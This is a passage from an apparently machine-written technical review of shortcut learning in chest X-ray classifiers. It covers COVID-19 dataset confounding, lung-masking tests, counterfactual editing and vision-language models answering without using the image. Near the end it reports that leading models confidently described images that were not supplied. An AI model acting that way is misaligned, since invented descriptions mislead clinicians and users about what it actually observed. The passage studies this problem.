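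Unequal error rates do not prove that a model uses a demographic shortcut. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models for 13 findings, including pneumonia, at two hospitals that recorded race. Within each hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups. But at one hospital, 107 of the models had significantly different false-positive rates between groups, with a median gap of 12 false positives per 100 films without the finding. At the other, 54 models did, with a median gap of 6.

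This pattern arises when a model gives one group higher scores overall but ranks patients equally well within each group. A shortcut that raised every score in a group by the same amount could produce it, and so could real differences between the groups in age or severity of illness. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the decision threshold for each group before retraining the model.

Projection may be part of the explanation. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in missed diagnoses by choosing separate thresholds for AP and PA films. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) offer a more direct check. They trained a network on the disease and the attribute together to test whether a shortcut contributed to the unfairness, and found that in some cases it did not.

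### Cropping the film to the lungs

If a cue lies outside the lungs, removing that part of the image might stop a model from using it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks on MIMIC-CXR films after either cropping them to a rectangle around the lungs or masking everything except the lungs and a small margin around them. They then froze each network and measured how well its features predicted race.

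On X-rays from Stanford, the AUC for predicting race was 0.623 without preprocessing, 0.593 with cropping and 0.566 with masking. Cropping barely changed the average AUC for diagnosis, from 0.742 to 0.738, but masking lowered it to 0.696. The sharp edge of a mask can become a cue, and masking may discard useful context.

Sutariya and Petersen call cropping an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning, but the evidence for this is weak. On films from Boston, cropping barely changed the AUC for race (0.641, against 0.639). The lower figure at Stanford may only mean that the racial signal transferred less well between hospitals. Race and projection both affect the whole film, including the lungs, so a crop cannot remove either. Dack and Dai's networks could still identify the source dataset almost perfectly after similar cropping.

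### Cues that nobody recorded

Adversarial training, weighting and the penalties all require the cue's value for every training film. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that someone must suspect the shortcut beforehand, and Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that the archive must have recorded it. Zech and colleagues could not have included Mount Sinai's inverted greyscale in a loss function, because they noticed it only after training. Transfer learning does not require the cue's values during training, but researchers still need them to check that the first disease is unrelated to the cue.

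Handling several cues at once is harder than handling one. Jabbour and colleagues tested each attribute separately. Makar's penalty compares two groups, so a cue with more than two values needs a term for every pair, or ten terms for five scanner makers. As the number of cues grows, films with unusual combinations soon become too rare to weight reliably. Müller and Berens add that after one known cue is removed, a network may rely on the others instead.

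## COVID-19 pneumonia: when every positive image comes from a different source

Rebalancing, penalties and adversarial training can stop a model from relying on a known cue only if some training X-rays show the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue. The datasets that researchers assembled in 2020 to detect COVID-19 usually had no such X-rays. The X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from one collection and those of everybody else came from another, so any feature that identified the collection also identified the label.

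### One collection of positives, another of negatives

Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of the new disease were public. Most researchers took their positive films from GitHub-COVID, an online repository of images copied from journal articles and websites or uploaded by doctors. It held only 144 frontal films when Maguolo and Nanni (2020) examined it that spring for *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. Negative films were easy to find in older archives such as ChestX-ray14.

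Maguolo and Nanni describe a study that combined 50 COVID-19 X-rays from the repository with 50 X-rays of healthy people from another collection and reported 98% accuracy. They contrast this with the AUC of 0.80 obtained by a group that collected both kinds of X-rays itself and trained on 250 of each.

A rule that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone had an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data. When all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, such a rule has an AUC of 1, so a network can score perfectly on internal tests without using the lungs.

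DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding. They point out that it also rules out popular remedies that train a network to ignore a film's source. In these datasets, the source and the diagnosis are the same variable, so a score that is independent of the source is also independent of the disease. Weighting fails too, because the datasets contain no exceptions to weight more heavily, such as a COVID-19 film from the negative archive.

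### Children as controls for adults

Many studies took their COVID-negative X-rays from a collection of 5,856 images of children in China, some healthy and some with bacterial or viral pneumonia. The collection was popular because it was on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and was already sorted by type of pneumonia. The children were between one and five years old, while the COVID-19 patients were almost all adults.

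A small child's ribcage differs from an adult's in size and shape, and the X-ray often shows more of the body. *Explainable Machine Learning for COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification With Texture-Based Features Extraction* notes that hospitals also usually use less radiation for children. A network could therefore appear to detect COVID-19 when it is distinguishing children from adults.

The practice was common. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found the children's films in 16 of the 61 studies they reviewed in detail for *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. Many of those studies did not mention the patients' ages. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) covers 46 papers that reported accuracies above 90%, and its list of control datasets links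 20 of them to the children's films.

Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the 61 models, which used X-rays or CT scans, was of potential clinical use. They rated 45 of the studies as having a high risk of bias in the choice of patients. Only 13 studies tested their model on outside data, and one of those had unknowingly trained on the same data. The review covers work up to October 2020. It left out more than 250 papers, some from leading journals, because of poor documentation, so it does not show that every model of the period was useless.

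Researchers could easily mistake a test set for external data, because some datasets reuse images from others. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and released under a new name. COVIDx, one of the best known, combined COVID-19 films from GitHub-COVID and three other sources with control films from a pneumonia competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Arias-Garzón and colleagues note that the competition films are a subset of the NIH archive. Anyone who trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on the RSNA films would therefore be testing on films from the same hospital, and perhaps from the same patients.

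Films copied from journals are also biased toward severe or unusual cases, because doctors tend to publish those. But a diagnostic tool would be most useful for patients whose disease is still mild.

### Training on one pair of archives and testing on another

DeGrave and colleagues wanted to find out what networks learn from such data. They built two datasets, each from a pair of archives:

| | COVID-19 films | Other films |
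|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | GitHub-COVID: 408 films, 262 patients | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 films, 30,805 patients |
| Dataset II | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 films, 1,015 patients | PadChest: 96,270 films, 63,939 patients |

Dataset I was built to resemble the data in the published studies. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer test, because its two archives came from the Valencia region of Spain and were released by the same research team. But PadChest came from one hospital and the COVID-19 films from several, and the two archives covered different years.

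The researchers discarded side views and films of patients lying down, then trained a DenseNet-121 much as the published studies had done. The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new films from the same archives but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. If this means half of the margin over chance, a perfect AUC would fall to 0.75. The networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own archives and badly on the others. This surprised the researchers, who had expected data from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts.

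Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same pattern when they compared COVID-19 with other pneumonias in adults. They cropped every film to a box around the lungs. A network trained on COVID-19 films from Hannover and pneumonia films from NIH had an AUC of 1.00 on new films from those sources and 0.38 on films from elsewhere. For a network trained on the two Valencia archives, the figures were 0.96 and 0.63.

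An AUC of 0.38 is worse than random guessing, so the network must have relied on something whose link to COVID-19 was reversed at the new hospitals.

The Hannover network became more accurate on the new sources after further training on 80 COVID-19 films from Valencia and 80 pneumonia films from Stanford. But the films for each diagnosis again came from a single source, so the network could have improved just by learning to tell Valencia films from Stanford films. Ben Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they had not shown it learned anything medically relevant.

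### Other explanations for the drop

Before blaming shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations.

The team tested whether the network was too complex, because some earlier research had suggested that models with more capacity, meaning a greater ability to fit complicated patterns, are more likely to learn spurious cues. They trained AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and a logistic regression on 1,024 features from a network trained only on photographs. Both lost at least as much performance on the outside films as the original network did. This fits the theory, since even a model with two weights keeps relying on a mark that matches the label on every training film. The original network also predicted the 14 ChestX-ray14 labels alongside COVID-19, and training it without them did not help.

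The label could also have changed meaning between datasets. Films in journal articles usually show visible disease, which is why doctors publish them. In the Valencia data, "positive" meant a positive laboratory test, and some of those patients may have had clear lungs. A network that had correctly learned the signs of COVID-19 would call those films negative. The researchers checked this by counting a Valencia film as positive only if the radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, and the drop in performance remained.

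The relabelling does not rule out every difference between the patients. Published cases may be more severe than those in a regional archive even when both show visible disease, and milder cases are harder to detect. Stronger evidence for shortcuts came from examining which features the networks used.

### From heatmaps to edited films

DeGrave and colleagues began with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares the film *x* with reference films *x′*, here COVID-negative films from the training data. It gives pixel *i* the importance

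φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here *f* is the network's output and α is a random number between 0 and 1, so the slope is measured at points between the reference film and the real one. For a linear model, the formula reduces to the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and its average value across the reference films. A white pixel in a laterality marker therefore receives a large attribution if the model gives that position a large weight and most negative films are dark there.

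The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, as well as arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the GitHub-COVID films. On one positive film, the strongest signal came from the bottom corners, and on another only the diaphragm stood out. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in either place.

Because a map shows only where a network is sensitive, the team also used CycleGAN, a method that trains four networks. One edits negative films to look positive, and another does the reverse. The other two are trained to distinguish edited films from real ones, which pushes the editing networks to reproduce whatever distinguishes positive films from negative ones. To discourage needless changes, the method applies a penalty when a film edited in one direction and then the other differs from the original.

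The editors whitened the lungs to make a film look positive and darkened them to make it look negative, so the datasets did contain real signs of the disease. But they also added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned the edited films to the opposite class. This shows that the edits included most of what the classifiers used, but because the lungs and the markers changed together, it doesn't show which edits mattered.

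To test whether the network relied on laterality markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers by hand between one positive and one negative film, leaving everything else unchanged. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size between the two films. If pasting alone had changed the network's output, the random patches should have had similar effects.

They then tested the position of the shoulders, which tended to touch the upper border in the positive films and sit slightly lower in the negative ones. They moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative film into its top corners. As a control, they moved 1,000 random patches to the same corners.

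| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from the negative film pasted on the positive film | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the positive film pasted on the negative film | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative film moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

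The last column is calculated from the published *p*-values, which equal (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *r* is the number of random patches with a larger effect and *n* is 1,000. A change of 13.85 means that the new marker alone would raise the network's estimated chance of COVID-19 from one in a million to about 50%.

Here, the researchers changed the marker and saw the disease prediction change. The account of the metal token in the study by Zech and colleagues lacked evidence of this kind. The *p*-values show that the marker mattered more than nearly all other patches of its size on these particular films, but not how often a marker would change the prediction for other patients.

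### Shortcuts that pass an external test

A marker that only one archive uses is relatively easy to catch because a network that depends on it does badly elsewhere, but some cues also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the film's projection, and both kinds of network worked well when moved from one dataset to the other. Differences in patient positioning were also similar in the two datasets. A COVID-19 classifier could use any of these cues and keep part of its score on films from other hospitals.

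A hypothetical example shows how large that part could be. Suppose that 80% of COVID-19 patients at each of two hospitals have AP films, compared with 30% of the other patients. If a network recognised the projection and ignored the lungs, the formula for a rule that uses only the group would give it an AUC of (0.80 + 0.70)/2, or 0.75, on both the internal and external tests, so comparing the two scores would not reveal the shortcut.

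An external test can therefore expose a shortcut, but passing one does not prove that a network bases its predictions on the lungs. This is the study's main methodological lesson, and it applies to any disease that changes how hospitals take X-rays.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of it was lost on films from outside hospitals, and that some of the rest came from cues that are not signs of the disease but still work at those hospitals. The conclusion is plausible, but although they showed that networks can recognise sex and projection at new hospitals, they did not measure how much the classifiers used either. Some of the loss could also reflect differences between patients.

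Ben Ahmed and colleagues suspected the same problem when their Valencia network correctly classified 88% of COVID-19 films from Arkansas, compared with 68% for their Hannover network. Cues that carry over could explain this result, but the Arkansas collection contained only COVID-19 patients, so a network that labeled most unfamiliar films positive would also have scored well.

### Blacking out the lungs

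A more direct way to test for shortcuts is to hide the lungs and see whether a network can still predict the label. Maguolo and Nanni shrank each film so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square up to 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet to identify which of four archives each film came from: GitHub-COVID, ChestX-ray14, CheXpert or the children's films. For every pair of archives, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999. A COVID-19 detector trained on the same archives could have got similar results from the edges of the films.

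In a second experiment, the network had to separate COVID-19 films from the rest, again with the centre blacked out. This time the negative test films came from an archive that had supplied no training data. The AUC fell to 0.68 when that archive was ChestX-ray14 and to 0.62 when it was CheXpert. With the children's films, the AUC was between 0.36 and 0.42, depending on how the researchers divided the COVID-19 films.

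Maguolo and Nanni offer a convincing explanation. GitHub-COVID mixes images from all over the world and has no consistent look, while each of the other archives has one. The network seems to have learned to recognise the negative archives it was trained on and to label everything else COVID-19. The children's films looked less like those archives than the COVID-19 films did, so they received the highest scores.

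Pneumonia datasets that predate COVID-19 have a similar weakness, even when positives and negatives come from the same archive. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) used a segmentation network to outline the lungs on each film, then removed them. Classifiers trained on what was left still separated pneumonia from control films with an AUC of about 0.88 in PadChest, 0.79 in the RSNA films and 0.74 in CheXpert. When the researchers combined 424 films from GitHub-COVID with 4,878 control films from CheXpert, removing the lungs made little difference to classifier performance.

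In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 93,203 PadChest films, blacking out a whole rectangle containing the lungs. The AUC for pneumonia was still at least 0.74. They also showed films to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The films with hidden lungs included 35 instances of the diseases under study, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

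These experiments show that the label can be predicted from outside the lungs, so a high score on such a dataset is not evidence that a network uses the lungs. Most of the masked results, however, come from new networks trained only on the background, so they do not show that a network trained on whole films uses the same information. Such a network might rely on the lungs instead.

Sourget and colleagues partly closed this gap by giving masked films to a network trained on whole ones. For effusion, its AUC was 0.86 when they hid the lungs and 0.47 when they showed only the lungs. These scores don't necessarily show that the network relied on a shortcut, because an effusion collects around the lungs, and cutting closely along their outline may remove the fluid itself. When the researchers showed the whole rectangle around the lungs, the AUC rose to 0.91.

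The background also contains medical information. The heart, the diaphragm and the space between the lungs can change with disease, and part of the lung lies behind the heart and diaphragm, where a mask may not cover it. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues expected the AUC without the lungs to fall to 0.5 in an unbiased dataset, but that standard is too strict. This medical information could explain an AUC of 0.6, though it is hard to explain 0.88 that way.

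The mask can itself reveal the disease, because pneumonia blurs the edge of the lung and a segmentation program may draw a different outline on a diseased lung than on a healthy one. A network could then learn the shape of the masked area. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues checked this on PadChest by replacing the outlines with rectangles, and the results barely changed. They fitted the rectangles to the lungs, which removed the details of the outline but still showed the size of the lungs.

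When tested on whole films from ChestX-ray14, the pneumonia networks that Sourget and colleagues had trained without the lungs scored only 0.52 to 0.55, compared with 0.62 for a network trained on whole films. The unfamiliar format may account for much of the difference, because the networks trained on masked films had never seen whole ones, and a network trained on the lungs alone also scored only 0.55. The low scores are therefore limited evidence that the background cues were specific to PadChest.

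### Contrast and sharpness

*Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) still recommends showing a COVID-19 classifier only the lungs, based mainly on heatmaps. It reports a precision of 95.21% on a held-out part of its own data. Cropping to the lungs removes markers, wires and arrows. But the network from Ben Ahmed's group that scored 0.38 on outside films had been trained on images cropped to the lungs, so something inside the crop must also have revealed the source.

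Contrast and sharpness are likely shortcuts. They depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the software that processes the image, and they affect every pixel, including those in the lungs. They are also difficult to correct, because a filter that evened out contrast could hide the white patches that can be signs of pneumonia.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to look for these cues before anyone trains a classifier:

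1. Take 46,894 normal films from MIMIC-CXR and divide them at random into two halves.
2. Change the contrast, or the sharpness, of every film in one half.
3. Train a network to tell the halves apart. Neither half shows disease, so the network can learn only the change. This network is the "detective".
4. Check that it cannot separate positive from negative films in a COVID-19 dataset without the cue, but can do so once someone adds the cue to one of the classes.
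5. Apply it to other COVID-19 datasets. An AUC far from 0.5 means that the cue differs between positive and negative films.

For the check in step 4, Zhang and colleagues used positive and negative films taken at the same hospitals during the same months of 2020, all from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system. The detective models' AUCs on these films ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. After the researchers added the cue, the models separated the classes perfectly.

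On COVIDx, the sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81. Both networks separated COVID-19 patients from other people even though none of their training films showed COVID-19, since those films dated from 2016 or earlier. On three datasets compiled by medical institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One of the three was from the Valencia region, like Dataset II, but its negative films came from the same COVID-19 project as its positive ones instead of from PadChest.

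Synthetic films can introduce the same cues. The contrast detective almost perfectly separated real normal films from ones made by an image generator, even though the generated films looked realistic. Researchers who use a generator to make up for a shortage of positive films could therefore give the positives a recognisable contrast.

Zhang and colleagues then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford films, and tested both on the other three datasets. The two training sets were similar in size.

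| Trained on | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC (many institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The COVIDx classifier performed far better on its own data but far worse on all other data. Contrast and sharpness may not explain all of the difference, because the sources of COVIDx also differ in their markers, positioning and patients. The comparison still shows how much the choice of data matters, and it supports the advice DeGrave and Janizek gave in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They wanted every hospital in a study to supply both positive and negative films, and said that better data had helped their models far more than a new architecture.

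The Henry Ford classifier's steady scores are encouraging, and 0.78 is close to the 0.80 reported by the early study that used its own films of both kinds. But the tests for shortcuts covered only contrast and sharpness. If all four hospital datasets contained more bedside films of COVID-19 patients than of other patients, a classifier that relied partly on the projection could have produced the same scores.

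## Models trained on many diseases: other illnesses as the cue for pneumonia

Besides the hospital, the equipment and the kind of patient, a network can use another disease on the same film as a cue for pneumonia. Pneumonia is more common in people who already have an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, so a network can do well by raising its pneumonia score whenever the film shows signs of other disease. An enlarged heart is not a sign of pneumonia, but it is a real radiographic finding, so this shortcut is harder to recognise than reliance on a laterality marker.

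### Why a sick-looking chest raises every score

Most current classifiers predict a dozen or more findings. The outputs share every layer of the network except the last, and the loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for the findings. To predict an enlarged heart, the shared layers have to compute something like the heart's width, which is then available to the pneumonia output. Training favours cues that are easy to extract, and the network has already extracted this one. If the two labels tend to occur together, the loss does not penalise the pneumonia output for using heart width.

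Training on whole reports can have a similar effect. The reports of very ill patients list many problems together, so a model that learns to match X-rays with reports can partly succeed by estimating how ill the patient looks.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, argue that researchers have underestimated this source of shortcuts. Their patient counts give an idea of its size. They used 64,628 PA films of adults from the NIH archive, of which 586 had the pneumonia label and 37,452 had no disease label at all. A rule that scored films only by whether they had any disease label would rank all the pneumonia films above the 58% of other films that have none, and tie them with the rest. By the formula for the hospital-only rule, its AUC would be (1 + 0.58)/2, or 0.79. The best network in the study had an AUC of 0.80 for pneumonia on NIH films. The comparison favors the rule, because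 pneumonia itself counts as a label and no network can tell perfectly whether a radiologist found something. Still, a network that detected only illness in general could score fairly well on pneumonia.

### Adding one disease to a normal film

Testing whether a model relies on other diseases requires films that differ in only one disease. Real patients rarely provide such films, so Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod, an image editor that makes counterfactual images. It changes one feature of a real film and keeps the rest as far as possible.

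RoentMod uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step under the guidance of a text prompt. This one, called RoentGen, had learned from the films and reports in MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset. It normally starts from pure noise and produces a new film. RoentMod starts from an existing one:

1. Compress the film into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. Add noise. A strength setting runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the most change).
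3. Remove the noise in steps, guided by a prompt such as "left upper lobe mass".
4. Expand the result into a full film.

Moderate noise preserves the patient's broad anatomy, and the prompt guides how the model fills in the lost detail. The team set the noise strength to 0.4 after a radiologist compared settings on five X-rays.

They then applied eight prompts to each of 100 normal Boston films, producing 800 edited films. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read half of these without knowing the prompts. The two readers judged 93% of the edited films realistic. They saw the requested disease on 89% of the edits for pneumonia, 92% for an enlarged heart, 93% for effusion, 97% for oedema (fluid in the lungs, usually from heart failure) and 99% each for a mass and a hernia. They saw emphysema on only 76% of its edits and lung nodules on only 70%, so the team dropped both.

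### What happened to the pneumonia score

Cooke and colleagues tested four public models. Two were DenseNet-121 classifiers from the TorchXRayVision software library, one trained only on NIH films and one on four archives. The other two were foundation models: Google's ElixrB, trained on films and reports, and Ark+, trained on six public datasets.

Each model scored a normal film and its six edited versions. Because the models' scores are scaled differently, the researchers converted each score to a percentile among that model's scores for the whole collection. A rise of 60 percentile points could take a film from the 15th percentile to the 75th.

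ElixrB was affected most. The edits raised its pneumonia and oedema scores by 58 to 75 points, which put a typical edited film above at least 58% of the collection. The classifier trained on four archives also gave much higher pneumonia scores after the editor added oedema, a mass or an enlarged heart. The effect was smaller in the classifier trained only on NIH films. Ark+ was affected least, but an added mass still raised its scores for every disease by 20 to 58 points.

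### Could the higher scores be justified?

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models probably use other diseases as shortcuts. Their results show that the pneumonia scores are not specific to pneumonia, but a shortcut is only one possible reason for this.

The edits often changed more than the prompt requested. The readers saw an enlarged heart on 92% of the oedema edits, which makes sense because heart failure causes both, but also on 35 to 50% of the edits for every other disease. A higher pneumonia score on a film with an added mass could therefore be partly a response to an enlarged heart. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the reported changes are medians, and a change limited to fewer than half of the films would leave the median near zero.

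The readers saw no unedited films, so it is unclear how often the editor really enlarged the heart. The originals had normal reports, but the Boston films were not limited to PA views, and the heart looks larger on AP films, so the readers might have called some of the originals enlarged too. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of unedited controls may also have made the realism ratings too high.

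The test of the four models also lacked a control. RoentMod rebuilds the whole image and may leave traces invisible to a person but detectable by a network. Editing normal films with a prompt for a normal chest would have shown how much the rebuilding alone changed the scores. But the models reacted very differently to the same edits, so traces could explain the results only if some models were much more sensitive to them than others.

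Some of the rise is also medically reasonable. Oedema fills the air spaces with fluid, so it can look much like pneumonia on an X-ray. A mass can block an airway, and infection often develops behind the blockage. The enlarged heart is a clearer test of shortcut learning because it lies outside the lungs and does not look like an infection.

How much an enlarged heart should raise the pneumonia score depends on how much information it adds to what the lungs already show. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia and that, among patients whose lungs look alike, the heart is enlarged in 30% of those with pneumonia and 20% of those without. An enlarged heart then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 5% to 7.3%. A model that went from 5% to 40% would be multiplying the odds by almost 13. The comparison has to be between patients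 with similar lungs because lung changes tend to accompany an enlarged heart, and the model would otherwise count those changes twice.

Percentiles cannot show whether a rise is too large. Where pneumonia is rare, most films have similar low probabilities, so a small increase can move a film past thousands of others. A more informative test would compare the predicted probabilities with the actual rate of pneumonia among real patients who have enlarged hearts and otherwise similar films. Another would use only patients with enlarged hearts. A model that relies on the lungs would still rank those with pneumonia above the others, while one that relies on the heart would do little better than chance.

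ElixrB's similar responses are the best evidence for a shortcut in these results. A hernia and oedema provide very different amounts of information about pneumonia, so sound inference should produce very different rises in the pneumonia prediction.

### Training on the edited films

Cooke and colleagues next trained their own DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real NIH films and 136,000 generated ones. They made the generated films by having the editor add one disease at a time to artificial normal films. For each disease the prompt had not requested, they set the training label to the rate at which the readers had seen that disease on edits of the same kind. An oedema edit, for example, had a label of 0.92 for an enlarged heart.

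The table gives the AUC for pneumonia, with the NIH-only TorchXRayVision classifier and Ark+ for comparison.

| Test films | NIH-only classifier | Trained with edited films | Ark+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (internal) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Pneumonia detection improved by 0.06 internally and by 0.02 to 0.03 at the other hospitals. Across the six diseases, the internal gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.19. In Spain, detection improved by 0.01 to 0.11 for five diseases and worsened by 0.01 for masses. Ark+ was trained on films from Boston and Stanford but not from Spain, and it was still far ahead in Spain. A larger and more varied set of real films therefore seems to help more than the edits.

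Something other than removing a shortcut may explain the gains. The NIH-only classifier was a ready-made model, so the two networks differ in more than the edited films. The new network also had 136,000 extra images from a generator trained on films of Boston patients, and the added variety alone could have helped. A fair control would be a network trained on the same number of generated films, with diseases occurring together as often as in real patients.

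When the researchers repeated the editing test, most of the unwanted rises had disappeared. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the same editor had produced both the training and test films. The new network still overestimated pneumonia on films with an added mass. It also tended to score one disease too low when another was present. Each training edit had added a single disease, so in the generated films one disease was evidence against the others. A network that learned this new spurious correlation could miss pneumonia in a patient with heart failure.

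### When the question gives away the answer

General-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude can also answer questions about chest films. In these vision-language models, one part of the network converts the image into a form that a language model can process together with text. Unlike CheXNet, which received only a film, they also receive a question and often the patient's history, so a cue can be in the text instead of the image.

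Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems with publicly available weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest films from Boston. One of them, MedGemma-27B-text, is a medical language model that received no films. It answered yes to 92.6% of questions about whether a named finding was present. On a set of questions where every finding was present, it was right 91.8% of the time and outscored the multimodal systems that used the films. On a set where the correct answer was yes for 46% of the questions, it was right only 46.4% of the time.

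The model used the question as a shortcut, much as models in the study by Zech and colleagues used the hospital mark. In both cases, the shortcut worked only because of how researchers had put the data together. When researchers asked the same question about both sick and healthy patients, the name of the finding no longer helped the model predict the answer.

In a more extreme test, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) trained a text-only language model on multiple-choice questions from ReXVQA, the largest public set of questions about chest films, with all the films removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, but on held-out questions it outscored every leading vision-language model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and options evidently contains patterns that reveal the answers. As with the networks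 trained on films with the lungs blacked out, this does not show that models given the whole film rely on such cues.

Asadi and colleagues therefore also withheld the images from leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. That figure is somewhat misleading, because models can also get answers right by guessing. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 80% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have kept 63% of its accuracy. It is harder to dismiss the finding that leading models, when asked about missing images without being told they were missing, confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they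 tried.

Removing the image reduces accuracy more for some models than for others. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) describes a test that replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blank placeholders. Lotfinia and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 2.4 to 8.5 points for three other models.

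### Swapping the film

Removing the film mainly reveals a model's default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the films with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three systems that normally used the films then gave only "no" answers to questions about findings, so their accuracy depended only on how often "no" was correct.

For their main test, the researchers instead replaced the film with one from another patient and kept the question the same. The new film had either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. A model that uses the film correctly should keep its answer if the labels match and change it if they differ.

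LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, output "yes" for every film. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the film was swapped for one with the opposite label and 13.6% when the new film had the same label, so its answers did not follow the label. Three other vision-language models and an image-only classifier changed 48 to 60% of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap and 18 to 26% after a same-label swap. These four models did better on pneumonia and consolidation, where they changed 67 to 92% of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap.

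The result for pneumonia is encouraging, but Lotfinia and colleagues point out that a swap also replaces any other diseases, tubes and bedside equipment on the film. A model that labelled every sick-looking chest as pneumonia could therefore pass this test.

A narrower test covered only the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. For pneumonia, a black rectangle there changed 53% of the correct answers from MedGemma-1.5-4B, 46% from Gemma-4-26B and 35% from Qwen3-VL-32B. An unchanged answer does not prove that a model used a shortcut, because signs of the disease may extend beyond the rectangle. Across eight findings, two radiologists who read the covered films changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers. On the original films from a balanced set of 200 cases, the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

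### Erasing the finding

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models in October and November 2026, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The images were chest films, colonoscopy pictures, breast ultrasounds, and MRI and CT scans. On 219 images with a lesion, the researchers erased it by filling the area with artificial tissue. They also made a control version with an edit of the same shape elsewhere and the lesion intact, the kind of check that the RoentMod experiment lacked. Their main measure was

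evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images where the model does not report the finding − the same share for control images

The gap is 1 for a model whose output always matches whether the lesion is present. It is 0 for a model whose output does not depend on the lesion, or one that outputs "absent" whenever an image looks edited.

The nine models were right on 83 to 89% of the images with a lesion. After the erasure, they still reported the finding on 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the images, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 52% and GPT-6 Astra at 59%. The gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47.

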